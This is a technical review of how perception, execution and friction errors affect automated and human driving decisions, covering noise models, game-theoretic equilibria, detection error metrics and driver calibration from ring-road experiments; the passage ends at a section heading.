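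Several misses in a row are much more likely when they share a cause than when they are independent. If each reading independently misses a motorcycle with probability 0.1, the chance of five misses in a row is one in 100,000. But a lorry that hides the motorcycle for a second causes every reading in that second to miss it.

Saturation occurs when a command exceeds what the car can physically do. Friction limits braking to about $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s²:

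$$\hat{a} = \max(a^*, -\mu g)$$

With $\mu = 0.3$, friction limits braking to 2.9 m/s². A command to brake at 2 m/s² produces the full 2 m/s², but an emergency command of 6 m/s² produces only 2.9 m/s². A multiplicative model that halved every command would be nearly right for the emergency stop but wrong for ordinary braking.

It would also suggest the wrong remedy. If the brakes delivered half of every command, the planner could double its commands. At the friction limit, a stronger command has no effect, so the car has to brake earlier. From 20 m/s, it needs 68 metres to stop at 2.9 m/s² and 33 metres at 6 m/s². Random errors also stop cancelling near the limit, because the cap removes errors towards harder braking but not those towards softer braking.

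In the blocked-lane simulation, Dai and colleagues limit acceleration and braking through the utility function, with a steep penalty that starts when the chosen action exceeds 4 m/s² of acceleration or 5 m/s² of braking. Braking at 5.5 m/s² lowers utility by about 7.5 points, while driving at exactly the speed limit adds 1. This discourages commands beyond what the car can do on a good road. On ice, a planner with the same settings would still plan as if the car could brake at 5 m/s².

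### How scaling noise changes one driver's decision

Suppose a car is off its desired position by $x$, and the driver chooses a correction $u$. The driver wants to remove the offset but also dislikes large corrections. With multiplicative execution error, the expected cost is

$$E\big[(x+(1+\eta)u)^2\big] + 0.1u^2$$

If $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, this expands to

$$(x+u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2 + 0.1u^2$$

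Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$2(x+u) + 2(\sigma^2+0.1)u = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = -\frac{x}{1.1+\sigma^2}$$

The gain is the fraction of the offset that the driver tries to correct. It is 1/1.1 = 0.91 without noise and 1/1.35 = 0.74 with $\sigma = 0.5$. If the driver kept the gain at 0.91 despite the noise, the expected cost would be about 15 per cent higher.

With additive noise, the best gain is still 0.91. The expected cost becomes $(x+u)^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 0.1u^2$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the added error, and this variance adds the same amount to the cost of every correction.

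When the noise is multiplicative, $\sigma^2$ adds to the effort weight. A driver with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an effort weight of 0.1 makes the same choices as a driver with perfect execution and a weight of 0.35. An observer who sees only the intended corrections therefore can't tell whether a driver has unreliable brakes or dislikes braking.

Proportional perception error also makes smaller corrections optimal. If the driver sees $(1+\eta)x$ instead of $x$ and executes perfectly, the best gain on the perceived offset is $1/\big(1.1(1+\sigma^2)\big)$, or 0.73 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

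Real driving involves a series of corrections. Control theorists have studied the repeated problem with multiplicative noise since the 1960s, as Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019) recount in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*. In a linear-quadratic problem, the state changes linearly and the costs are squares, as in the example above. The best action is then $u = -Kx$, with

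$$K = \Big(R + B^\top P B + \sum_j \beta_j B_j^\top P B_j\Big)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state and the action determine the next state, $R$ is the weight on effort, and $P$ measures the penalty an offset incurs from now on. The sum contains the execution noise. Each noise source $j$ has variance $\beta_j$, and the matrix $B_j$ describes how that source disturbs the action.

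When a driver corrects a single offset that would otherwise stay constant, with a weight of 1 on the offset and 0.1 on effort, the best gain is 0.92 without noise and 0.75 when execution noise has a variance of 0.25. Noise of the same variance that makes the offset itself grow or shrink at random raises the best gain slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94, because an offset left alone may get worse.

*Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) points out that the best gain doesn't depend on the noise when the noise is additive. According to *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021), it is easy to find systems in which ignoring multiplicative noise and designing the controller for additive noise alone causes mean-square instability, meaning that the average squared offset does not settle down.

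In the one-offset example, if execution is extremely unreliable ($\sigma = 1.2$), the noise-free gain of 0.92 makes the average squared offset grow by about 22 per cent per step. The gain that takes the noise into account is 0.40, which shrinks it by 41 per cent per step. Brakes this bad would be unusual, so the example illustrates the mechanism rather than a likely fault.

Multiplicative noise gives the state a non-normal distribution even when each source of noise is normal, so the Kalman filter may not be the best estimator when measurements are also noisy. *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2022) explains that the best linear estimator and controller then have to be calculated together.

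### Two drivers who share a correction

Now suppose two cars side by side are too close, and either can move over to widen the gap. Both drivers want the remaining offset to be small, but each pays only for their own effort:

$$J_i = E\big[(x+(1+\eta_1)u_1+(1+\eta_2)u_2)^2\big] + 0.1u_i^2$$

If the two execution errors are independent, this becomes

$$J_i = (x+u_1+u_2)^2 + \sigma_1^2u_1^2 + \sigma_2^2u_2^2 + 0.1u_i^2$$

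Each driver's best response satisfies

$$(0.1+\sigma_i^2)\,u_i = -(x+u_1+u_2)$$

The right-hand side is the same for both drivers, so in equilibrium the more reliable driver makes the larger correction. Without noise, $u_1 = u_2 = u$ and $0.1u = -(x+2u)$, so each driver supplies $1/2.1 = 0.476$ of the correction.

If only the first driver's execution is noisy, with $\sigma_1 = 0.5$, the two conditions give $0.35u_1 = 0.1u_2$, so $u_2 = 3.5u_1$. Substituting this into the first driver's condition gives $0.35u_1 = -(x+4.5u_1)$, so the first driver corrects $1/4.85 = 0.206$ of the offset $x$ and the second corrects 0.722. The second driver now makes most of the correction, although the combined correction falls only from 95 to 93 per cent of the offset.

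For $x = 1$, the unreliable first driver's expected cost falls from 0.025 to 0.020 because the second driver compensates for the unreliability. The second driver's expected cost rises from 0.025 to 0.068.

This depends on the second driver knowing about the problem. If the second driver believes both cars are reliable and supplies 0.476, the first driver's best response is 0.388. On average, 14 per cent of the offset then remains, compared with 7 per cent in equilibrium.

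The errors may also have a common cause, such as a wet road that affects both cars. If both drivers have $\sigma = 0.5$ and their errors are independent, each supplies 0.426 in equilibrium. If the errors are identical, each supplies only 0.385, because the errors in their corrections add up.

### Games with multiplicative noise

*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) extends this example to many players and continuous time. It derives the conditions for a Nash equilibrium when one noise source affects all the players' actions. The conditions with additive noise are the same as in a game without noise, but when the noise scales with the actions, each player's gain depends directly on the others' gains.

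Their numerical example has one state and two players. The noise enters the first player's action with a factor of 0.3, the second player's with 0.2, and the state itself with 0.2. The equilibrium gains are 1.352 and 1.208, compared with 1.458 and 1.207 without noise. The first player, whose action is noisier, therefore corrects about 7 per cent less, while the second player's gain hardly changes. The second player does not compensate by correcting more, as it does in the shared-correction example.

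Günther and colleagues also infer the players' costs from their behaviour. They sampled a million combinations of cost weights that met their conditions, and all were consistent with the same equilibrium. A driver's preferences are therefore ambiguous from observed driving, even when the noise is known exactly.

Noise can also make an equilibrium harder to compute. *Coupled-Improvement Policy Iteration in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Handwerker, Günther and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which all players update their best responses at the same time. In 1,000 random three-player games, its success rate dropped from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent as the noise grew. All three players may compensate for the same shortfall at once, overshoot, and then cut back together. In two-player games, the method was locally convergent at every equilibrium found. Solving all the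 players' conditions together succeeded in at least 98.9 per cent of the three-player runs at every noise level.

Dai and colleagues' betaNash also uses best responses, but it updates one car at a time. In *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues (2026) show that when three or more players update one at a time, whether the method converges to a given equilibrium can depend on the order in which they update. The failures of simultaneous updating are therefore a reason to test betaNash with scaling noise, but they don't show that it would fail.

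Other work covers different game structures. *Leader-Follower Mean Field LQG Games with Multiplicative Noise* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) derives strategies for one leader and many followers. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers players with different information and describes multiplicative noise as a possible extension. None of these papers simulates traffic, so the effect of scaling noise on a merge or a junction remains untested.

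### Does human execution error grow with the command?

A well-known theory of movement by Harris and Wolpert assumes that noise in a motor command is proportional to the command. *Modeling Inter-trial Variability of Saccade Trajectories*, a paper on rapid eye movements, writes this noise as random fluctuations multiplied by $k\,C(t)$, where $C(t)$ is the command and $k$ is a constant, so the variance grows with the square of the command. *Optimal Control of Saccades by Spatial-Temporal Activity Patterns* still described the experimental evidence for the assumption as limited in 2012.

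Measurements of muscle force support growth, but not strict proportionality. In *Performing Isometric Force Control in Combination with a Cognitive Task*, people held a steady force at 10 or 50 per cent of their maximum. The standard deviation rose from 0.38 to 1.34 per cent, so a fivefold increase in force produced about 3.5 times the variability. The model in *Predictive simulations of postural control* allows for such a pattern by adding a constant part to the proportional one:

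$$\text{standard deviation} = n_c + n_p\,u$$

With $n_c = 0.14$ and $n_p = 0.024$, this matches the two force measurements, though any two points fit a straight line.

The size of the noise also depends on where it is measured. *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation* found fluctuations of about 20 per cent in the electrical activity of muscles, whereas the variation in force is typically below 6 per cent. Muscles probably smooth out the faster fluctuations. A driving model needs the variation at the pedal or the wheel, so using the figure for electrical activity would overstate the error.

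The reason muscle force varies more as it increases is disputed. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* that the two usual explanations, irregular firing of motor nerve cells and incomplete merging of muscle twitches, account for neither most of the variability nor its growth with force. Their conclusion does not challenge the observation that stronger forces vary more.

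Evidence from steering is less direct. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* models the logarithm of a driver's largest steering angle as normally distributed, which makes errors multiplicative in the angle. The paper justifies this partly by citing earlier research on motor noise, so the model applies that research rather than independently testing it.

Some apparent execution error in steering may be perception error. In *Context-dependence of deterministic and nondeterministic contributions to closed-loop steering control*, Egger, Keemink and colleagues (2024) trained two monkeys to steer towards a target with a joystick. A model that added noise to the perceived steering error and passed the result through the normal steering response reproduced the remaining variability well. The noise closely resembled that from an earlier human steering task. Egger and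 colleagues call this noise multiplicative because the steering response multiplies it, but its size doesn't depend on the command. In the notation used here, it is $\varepsilon^s$ acting through $a^*(\hat{s})$. They compared the mix of slow and fast fluctuations, not their size, so some execution noise could still be present.

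## How large are the errors from sensors, weather and road surface, and which ones change the plan?

In the car-following example, the driver's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the gap and 0.3 metres per second for the relative speed. Software that detects vehicles in recordings of ordinary city traffic makes errors of about this size. Its errors grow with distance and in unfamiliar traffic, and it sometimes misses a road user.

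### Position, speed and heading

Many published error figures come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 20-second recordings of city driving, with surrounding objects labelled twice a second. *MambaFusion* (2026) combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its average errors on the nuScenes test set are 0.25 metres in position, 0.22 m/s in speed and 0.29 radians (17 degrees) in heading. *RLG-TPV* (2026) lists a detector that uses cameras and radar, with errors of 0.50 metres, 0.26 m/s and 0.53 radians (30 degrees) on the validation set. The heading averages include pedestrians and bicycles, whose direction is hard to see, so the error for cars alone is probably smaller.

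These position errors look smaller than they are, because the scoring averages them only over detections within 2 metres of a real object. A detection that is 2.1 metres off counts instead as one missed object and one false detection. The speed figures have a different weakness. Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026) point out in *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* that the usual camera and lidar datasets contain no measured speeds for the other vehicles, so the "true" speed has to be calculated from the annotated positions. For their dataset, they fitted all seven target vehicles with satellite and inertial receivers, which have a stated accuracy of 1 centimetre and 0.03 degrees under perfect conditions.

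Speed errors can be far larger when traffic differs from the training data. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on generated scenes with emergency vehicles, such as a fast ambulance cutting through a stop-and-go queue. Position errors stayed at 0.55 to 0.57 metres, but the speed error exceeded 3.1 m/s for every detector. In the car-following rule, a speed error of 3.1 m/s changes the chosen acceleration by about 1.9 m/s², while a gap error of 0.55 metres changes it by 0.11 m/s².

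Detection and speed estimates also get worse with distance. *AevaScenes* (2026) reports results for vehicles up to 400 metres away. Given five successive lidar frames, a detector called CenterPoint had a speed error of 1.65 m/s within 100 metres and 3.37 m/s beyond 200. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections, dropped from 0.79 to 0.52. With a single frame, which contains no visible motion, the speed error over the full range was 9.9 m/s. Adding the lidar's direct measurements of each point's speed reduced this to 3.7 m/s.

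### Missed road users

A partly hidden person is much harder to detect than a visible one. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27 per cent of largely hidden pedestrians and 3 per cent of visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were only slightly farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so distance probably explains little of the gap. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two real drives towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 miles per hour (11 m/s), the software detected the sign too late to be safe.

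Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) temporarily removed the lead vehicle from the perceived state. When the vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving, the car behind started braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, so the braking delay was longer than the shortest gaps.

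Published miss rates can also be too low, because they don't count vehicles that are missing from the annotations. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset, derives its labels from lidar and requires at least five lidar points on each vehicle. A check against the simulator's records found that the labels covered 99.9 per cent of vehicles closer than about 20 metres but only 72 per cent of those at 70 to 100 metres.

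### Rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness

Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions, which is the main reason for combining them.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur the image | Weaker returns; wet roads reflect the beam away | Some loss in heavy rain |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker returns; false echoes near the sensor | Little effect |
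| Snow | Flakes and covered markings hide detail | Echoes from flakes | Wet snow on the cover can block it |
| Low sun | Overexposed areas hide objects | Some extra noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Noisy images outside lit areas | No effect | No effect |

Basic optics gives a rough estimate of how much fog weakens sensor signals. If visibility is $V$ metres, meaning that contrast falls to 5 per cent at that distance, a camera retains about $e^{-3d/V}$ of the contrast of an object $d$ metres away. Lidar light travels out and back, so lidar retains about $e^{-6d/V}$ of its clear-air signal. With a visibility of 100 metres, a camera retains 22 per cent of the contrast of a car 50 metres away, and lidar retains 5 per cent of its signal. For a car 100 metres away, the figures are 5 and 0.25 per cent. Fog barely weakens radar, because radar waves are far longer than fog droplets are wide.

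The position error that a given fog causes, in metres, is harder to estimate because roads, traffic and weather all change between recordings. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) note in *Occluded nuScenes* that very few datasets offer controlled, repeatable degradation of several sensors. They add artificial obstructions to real camera, lidar and radar recordings, while *FogDrive* simulates graded levels of fog. Both approaches isolate the cause of the error, but they replace real weather with a model of it.

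### Perception error models

Running a detector on simulated camera images is slow, and the images may not look real enough to provoke its usual mistakes. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) recommends a perception error model as a cheap substitute. The model learns the distribution of the perceived state given the true one,

$$\hat{s} \sim p(\hat{s} \mid s)$$

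and the simulator, which knows $s$, draws $\hat{s}$ from it and passes it to the planner. In *CoPEM* (2022), such a model has a set of conditions that affect perception, a rule for whether the system detects an object, and a distribution of errors for the objects it does detect. A simulated car ahead might have a high detection rate and small errors, and one off to the side a lower rate and larger errors.

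Models of this kind treat each object separately, but real errors are often related. A camera-based detector may report the same lorry twice at different distances, or get the headings of a whole row of parked cars wrong in the same way. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to model errors across the whole scene at once.

The detector is first run on real recordings, and its output for each frame is stored alongside the true objects and the map. The network starts with one slot for each true object and 128 spare slots that can become false detections. Each slot also has a set of hidden random numbers that determine its error.

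During training, one part of the network takes the detector's output and infers hidden numbers that would explain it. A second part learns to predict the distribution of those numbers from the true scene alone. A third part turns the numbers and the true scene into a list of detections, and training penalises any difference between this list and the detector's real output. In simulation there is no real detector output, so the model draws the hidden numbers from the learned distribution and passes the resulting detections to the planner.

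Hanselmann and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones by measuring the mismatch between each model and the error curves of a real detector, DETR3D. For position, the mismatch was 0.479 with a fixed normal distribution, 0.116 with the best model that treats objects separately, and 0.053 with theirs. For speed, the figures were 0.601, 0.204 and 0.133, in the same order. For heading, their model did not improve on the best simpler model, with a mismatch of 0.060 compared with 0.059.

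A planner's paths led to a collision in 3.40 per cent of scenes with DETR3D's real detections and in 3.56 per cent with a model's imitations of them, so the imitations were close enough for estimating the collision rate. Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for the most harmful errors, keeping each of the model's latent variables within three standard deviations of its mean. For another detector, BEVFormer, these errors raised the collision rate from 3.36 to 6.20 per cent. In the comparison they show for DETR3D, the harmful errors were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones. The search shows how much harm plausible errors can cause, but does not measure how often they would cause it. The test also checked three-second plans against recorded traffic, so the car could not notice a mistake and replan.

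Control engineers often use a cruder model of perception error so that they can prove mathematical guarantees. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) includes only missed detections and measurement noise, and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* adds a bounded bias.

### Steering, brakes and grip

To measure the execution error $\varepsilon^a$, researchers need a record of the commands and an independent record of the car's motion. *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026) combines the steering-wheel angle of a Nissan Leaf with satellite positions accurate to 1 centimetre to test how well simple vehicle models predict where the car goes. In *A Small-Scale Robot for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a one-sixth-scale car followed an oval at 1 to 2 m/s with a root-mean-square distance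 from the path of at most 7 centimetres. Multiplying that by six, to about 0.4 metres, gives a poor estimate for a full-size car at highway speed, because tyre forces and delays don't scale with length.

Hydraulic brakes typically need 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, and steering usually lags its command by about 0.1 seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.3 seconds for the whole chain from sensor to actuator. A car at 20 m/s travels 6 metres in that time.

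Friction has a larger effect. It limits deceleration to about $\mu g$, so a car at speed $v$ needs a distance of about $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop once the brakes are fully on. The table uses typical friction coefficients and a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h).

| Surface | $\mu$ | Strongest braking | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 6.9 m/s² | 29 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 51 m |
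| Ice | 0.1 | 1.0 m/s² | 204 m |

Actual values vary with tread, temperature and water depth, and $\mu$ can exceed 0.7 with good tyres on dry asphalt. An error in $\mu$ affects braking distance most where grip is poor. A planner that uses 0.75 when the true value is 0.70 underestimates the braking distance by 2 metres. On ice, using 0.15 when the true value is 0.10 underestimates it by 68 metres.

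Poor grip also makes perception errors more serious. On ice, a car at 20 m/s has to react to a stationary vehicle more than 200 metres away. At that range, the five-frame detector in *AevaScenes* had an average precision of 0.52 and a speed error of over 3 m/s.

### Estimating friction while driving

A car can estimate friction from how its tyres respond to braking. A braked wheel turns slightly more slowly than the car's speed implies, and the slip $\lambda$ is this difference as a fraction of the car's speed. Let $f$ be the braking force divided by the weight on the wheel. The brush model, a standard simplification that treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, relates the two:

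$$f = \mu\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{c\lambda}{3\mu}\right)^3\right]$$

The constant $c$ is the tyre's stiffness, and 20 is a plausible value. The equation holds up to a slip of $3\mu/c$, where the tyre reaches its limit and $f = \mu$.

Gentle braking at 1 m/s² uses $f \approx 0.1$. The model gives a slip of 0.526 per cent on the dry road ($\mu = 0.7$) and 0.549 per cent on the wet one ($\mu = 0.4$). At 20 m/s, the two wheel speeds differ by less than 5 millimetres per second. An error of 0.07 millimetres in the tyre's radius would have about the same effect. Gentle braking therefore reveals little about $\mu$ except that it is at least 0.1.

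The difference is obvious under braking at 3.9 m/s² ($f = 0.4$), where slip is 2.6 per cent on the dry road and 6 per cent on the wet one, but by then the wet tyre is already using all its grip. Steering can give an earlier warning, because the torque that pulls the wheels back to straight starts to fall before the sideways force reaches its maximum.

Cameras and temperature sensors can classify the road ahead without any braking, but they give a less precise estimate of friction than tyre response does. "Wet" covers a wide range of friction values, and a thin layer of ice can look like water. However, an estimate based on tyre response only describes the road the car has just crossed, and the next bend may be icier.

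### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

A perception error matters when it changes how the planner ranks its options. In a close merge out of a blocked lane, for example, misjudging the gap slightly can change that ranking.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced PKL, a score that compares a planner's output given the detected objects with its output given the true ones. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), Li and Yang object that a large change in path may be harmless while a small one may cause a crash, so they measure the change in expected utility instead.

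Let $p$ be the true distribution of the state and $q$ the distribution according to perception. Let $\bar{u}(a \mid q)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ under $q$, and let $a^*$ be the best action under $p$. For each alternative $a$, the error changes the advantage of $a^*$ by

$$\Delta(a) = \big[\bar{u}(a^* \mid q) - \bar{u}(a \mid q)\big] - \big[\bar{u}(a^* \mid p) - \bar{u}(a \mid p)\big]$$

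The score is the lowest value of $\Delta(a)$ over all the actions the planner considers. In practice, Li and Yang draw sample states from $p$ and $q$ and average the utilities.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide is driving on a road 6 metres wide. A traffic cone stands 2 to 3 metres left of the car's centre line, but perception places it 0 to 1 metre left, in the car's path. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the way and 0 otherwise, while an emergency stop always has a utility of −5. Driving on is actually better by 5 points but appears worse by 5, so the score is −10. If perception had placed the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right, the position error would have been more than twice as large, but the score would have been zero because the cone would still have appeared out of the way.

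Li and Yang also removed a stationary obstacle from the perceived state of a car driving at 14 m/s. The car needed about 30 metres to stop, and missing the obstacle was worst at that distance, because at 20 or 25 metres a collision was unavoidable even with perfect detection. PKL rated closer misses as worse. That ranking is partly defensible, because braking reduces the damage even when it can't prevent a collision. A car braking at 4 m/s² that is 5 metres short of stopping hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s instead of 14. Whether the score reflects this depends on how the utility function treats impact speed.

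Ten human drivers then judged 258 pairs of real scenes in which the scores ranked the errors differently. They agreed with the utility-based score in 61 per cent of the pairs where it differed from PKL, and in 82 per cent of those where it differed from the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, speed, size and heading. This is evidence that the utility-based score matches human judgement, though the drivers weren't predicting crashes.

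### High scores that end in collisions

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that barely lower a detection score but still make a car crash. They tested two planners in five scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their search first hides each vehicle completely to see which omissions cause a collision, then finds the shortest time a vehicle can be hidden and still cause one. A second stage restores detections at random, with small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change if the detection score rises and the car still crashes.

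In a left turn across traffic, the search found a crash with only one missed detection among 390. The other 389 had an average position error of 6 centimetres, and the nuScenes score was 0.98 out of 1. Lane following was harder to disrupt, and the best-scoring crash there required 148 misses among 475 detections.

Sadeghi and colleagues had already tuned the system until 100 random samples from a perception error model caused no collision in any scenario. Passing this test is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a system that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 independent trials. But small random changes to the harmful errors often removed the collision, so the dangerous combinations occupy small regions of the error space. Nobody knows their total probability, and Sadeghi and colleagues say it can't be computed in practice.

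Detected objects can be as much of a problem as missed ones. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), detected objects accounted for 71 to 85 per cent of collisions and objects that the planner's perception had missed for 10.6 to 20.7 per cent, depending on the planner.

### Braking effort and the value of a better look

Kaul and colleagues express each error as the effort needed to deal with it. For a missed vehicle at constant speed, with distance $R$, closing speed $\Delta v$ and delay $t_r$, the required braking is

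$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

For a false detection, the method adds up the speed the self-driving car would lose by braking for it. One phantom vehicle lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by a total of 7.2 m/s, although the braking at any moment was mild. Across three detection systems and two datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the method's thresholds for a critical error. The method still counts too many errors as critical because it ignores lanes. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path.

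Their thresholds are based on good grip, with a maximum braking of 10 m/s², and a missed vehicle becomes critical when avoiding it requires braking at 4 m/s². On the wet road in the table above, the car can brake at no more than 3.9 m/s². Suppose a car at 20 m/s detects a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it has to brake at 3.7 m/s², which is just possible in the wet. If it detects the vehicle 0.6 seconds later, it has to brake at 4.8 m/s². It can still stop in time on a dry road, but on the wet one it hits the vehicle at about 8 m/s.

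Better detection does not always improve the decision. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution and compared the resulting braking decisions with the one the true scene required. The higher resolution changed the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. Across several datasets and planners, it made the outcome worse in 34 to 62 per cent of the cases where it made any difference. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed, but wrongly placed it in the car's path, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

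Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to decide where to look more closely. Their method inserts a hypothetical object $x$ into the perceived scene at many positions and records those where the action would change:

$$Z = \{x : a^*(\hat{s} \cup \{x\}) \neq a^*(\hat{s})\}$$

It then runs the detector at high resolution only in those regions and around the detected objects that justify the current action. On three datasets, this used about a quarter of the pixels and gave the same braking decision as high resolution across the whole image in 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames. Low resolution alone gave the same decision in 79 to 93 per cent.

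For simple braking controllers, they prove under idealised conditions that the decision is always the same. The proof requires that objects that don't matter individually also don't matter together, which may not hold for a game-theoretic planner. Suppose car A can make room for car B by braking or by moving over. An unseen car behind A rules out braking, and one beside A rules out moving over. Either car alone may leave B's plan to merge unchanged, but if both are present, A can't make room.

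### Do ordinary detection scores predict driving?

Standard detection metrics predict driving performance better than their critics suggest. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planner and tested each one in the CARLA driving simulator. The nuScenes detection score had a correlation of 0.85 with driving performance and 0.91 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign). The average difference between the paths planned from detected and true objects had lower correlations, 0.78 and 0.77. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.90 to 0.96.

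The comparison used one planner and did not include PKL or Li and Yang's utility-based score. It also compared whole detectors, using results averaged over 36 routes. A score that ranks detectors well on average can still miss a single badly timed error, like the one Sadeghi and colleagues found in the left turn.

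## How are human errors of judgement and execution modelled and measured?

Researchers have to infer human errors from the way cars move, because no instrument records how long a driver believes a gap to be or how hard the driver meant to brake. By contrast, engineers can measure a detector's errors by comparing its output with the other car's satellite positions.

The forward problem is to generate a trajectory from a driver's utility function and noise level. Measuring human error is the inverse problem of finding the utility function and noise level that make a recorded trajectory most likely.

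### Twenty-two cars on a ring

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track 230 metres long, with an average gap of about 6 metres between bumpers. The experimenters told them to follow the car ahead safely while trying to hold 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed although nothing blocked the road. A camera at the centre recorded the cars for 250 seconds, with one pixel covering about 0.2 metres.

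Dai, Shen, Wang, Huang and Filev (2021) used these recordings in *Calibration of Human Driving Behavior and Preference Using Naturalistic Traffic Data* to estimate each driver's preferences and noise. They assumed that drivers choose accelerations with adaptiveSeek, the look-ahead rule described earlier, and built this rule into a Kalman filter. For each time step of a third of a second, the procedure computes the acceleration that a driver with trial preferences would choose, uses it to predict the car's position, and compares that with the recorded position. It then corrects its estimate of the state.

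In standard form, the score for a set of trial values is the log-likelihood

$$\ln L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t\left[\ln(2\pi S_t) + \frac{e_t^2}{S_t}\right]$$

where $e_t$ is the recorded position minus the predicted one and $S_t$ is the variance that the filter expects for this difference. If the trial noise is too small, the second term penalises ordinary errors heavily. If it is too large, the first term lowers the score. The best noise level makes $S_t$ match the typical squared error.

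The procedure has the advantage of needing only positions. However, an independent error of 0.2 metres in each position produces an error of 0.85 m/s in a speed calculated from two successive positions, and 4.4 m/s² in an acceleration calculated from three.

The model separates the analyst's estimate of where the car was, which changes with every new measurement, from the state that the driver perceived, $\hat{s}$, which determines the intended action $a^*$. Nobody recorded $\hat{s}$, so Dai, Shen and colleagues substituted smoothed camera data and held them fixed while the filter ran. The model therefore allows for misperception but does not estimate its size.

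The recordings also can't determine every preference. For example, under the penalty formula from the later ring-road work, a driver's penalty for closeness with a weight of 10 that fades over 3 metres is almost the same as one with a weight of 7 that fades over 3.3 metres. Both are 0.5 at a gap of 3 metres, and at 4 metres they are 0.12 and 0.14 respectively. Dai, Shen and colleagues found that the data could determine only about four independent combinations of parameters. They estimated the camera's measurement error, the acceleration noise, the driver's ideal speed and the risk premium, and set the rest by hand.

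Even with these four parameters, the best fit for a few drivers implied an implausibly high ideal speed or an implausibly low risk premium. Dai, Shen and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty that pulled both towards common values. The penalty hardly changed the fit to individual trajectories, but without it the simulated drivers could collide or fail to form waves. Two sets of preferences can thus fit one driver's recording about equally well and still produce very different traffic.

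The estimated measurement error was about 0.2 metres, or roughly one pixel, which is reassuring. The ideal speeds averaged about 25 per cent above the instructed 30 km/h. The acceleration noise is the least trustworthy of the four results, and Dai, Shen and colleagues warn that it is probably substantially overestimated. It absorbs errors from the rest of the model, including a time step that may be too long, an incomplete utility function, and the unknown difference between the smoothed data and what drivers perceived.

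When they simulated the fitted drivers together, they halved the acceleration noise to prevent collisions, but rare collisions still occurred in long runs. They suspect that at low speeds the noise should decrease as the car slows, instead of staying constant.

The exaggeration also affects the sorting of drivers into cautious, aggressive, fast but steady, and unsteady types. A driver whose perceptions differ from the smoothed data would look unsteady even with perfectly steady pedal control.

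### Three explanations for the same braking

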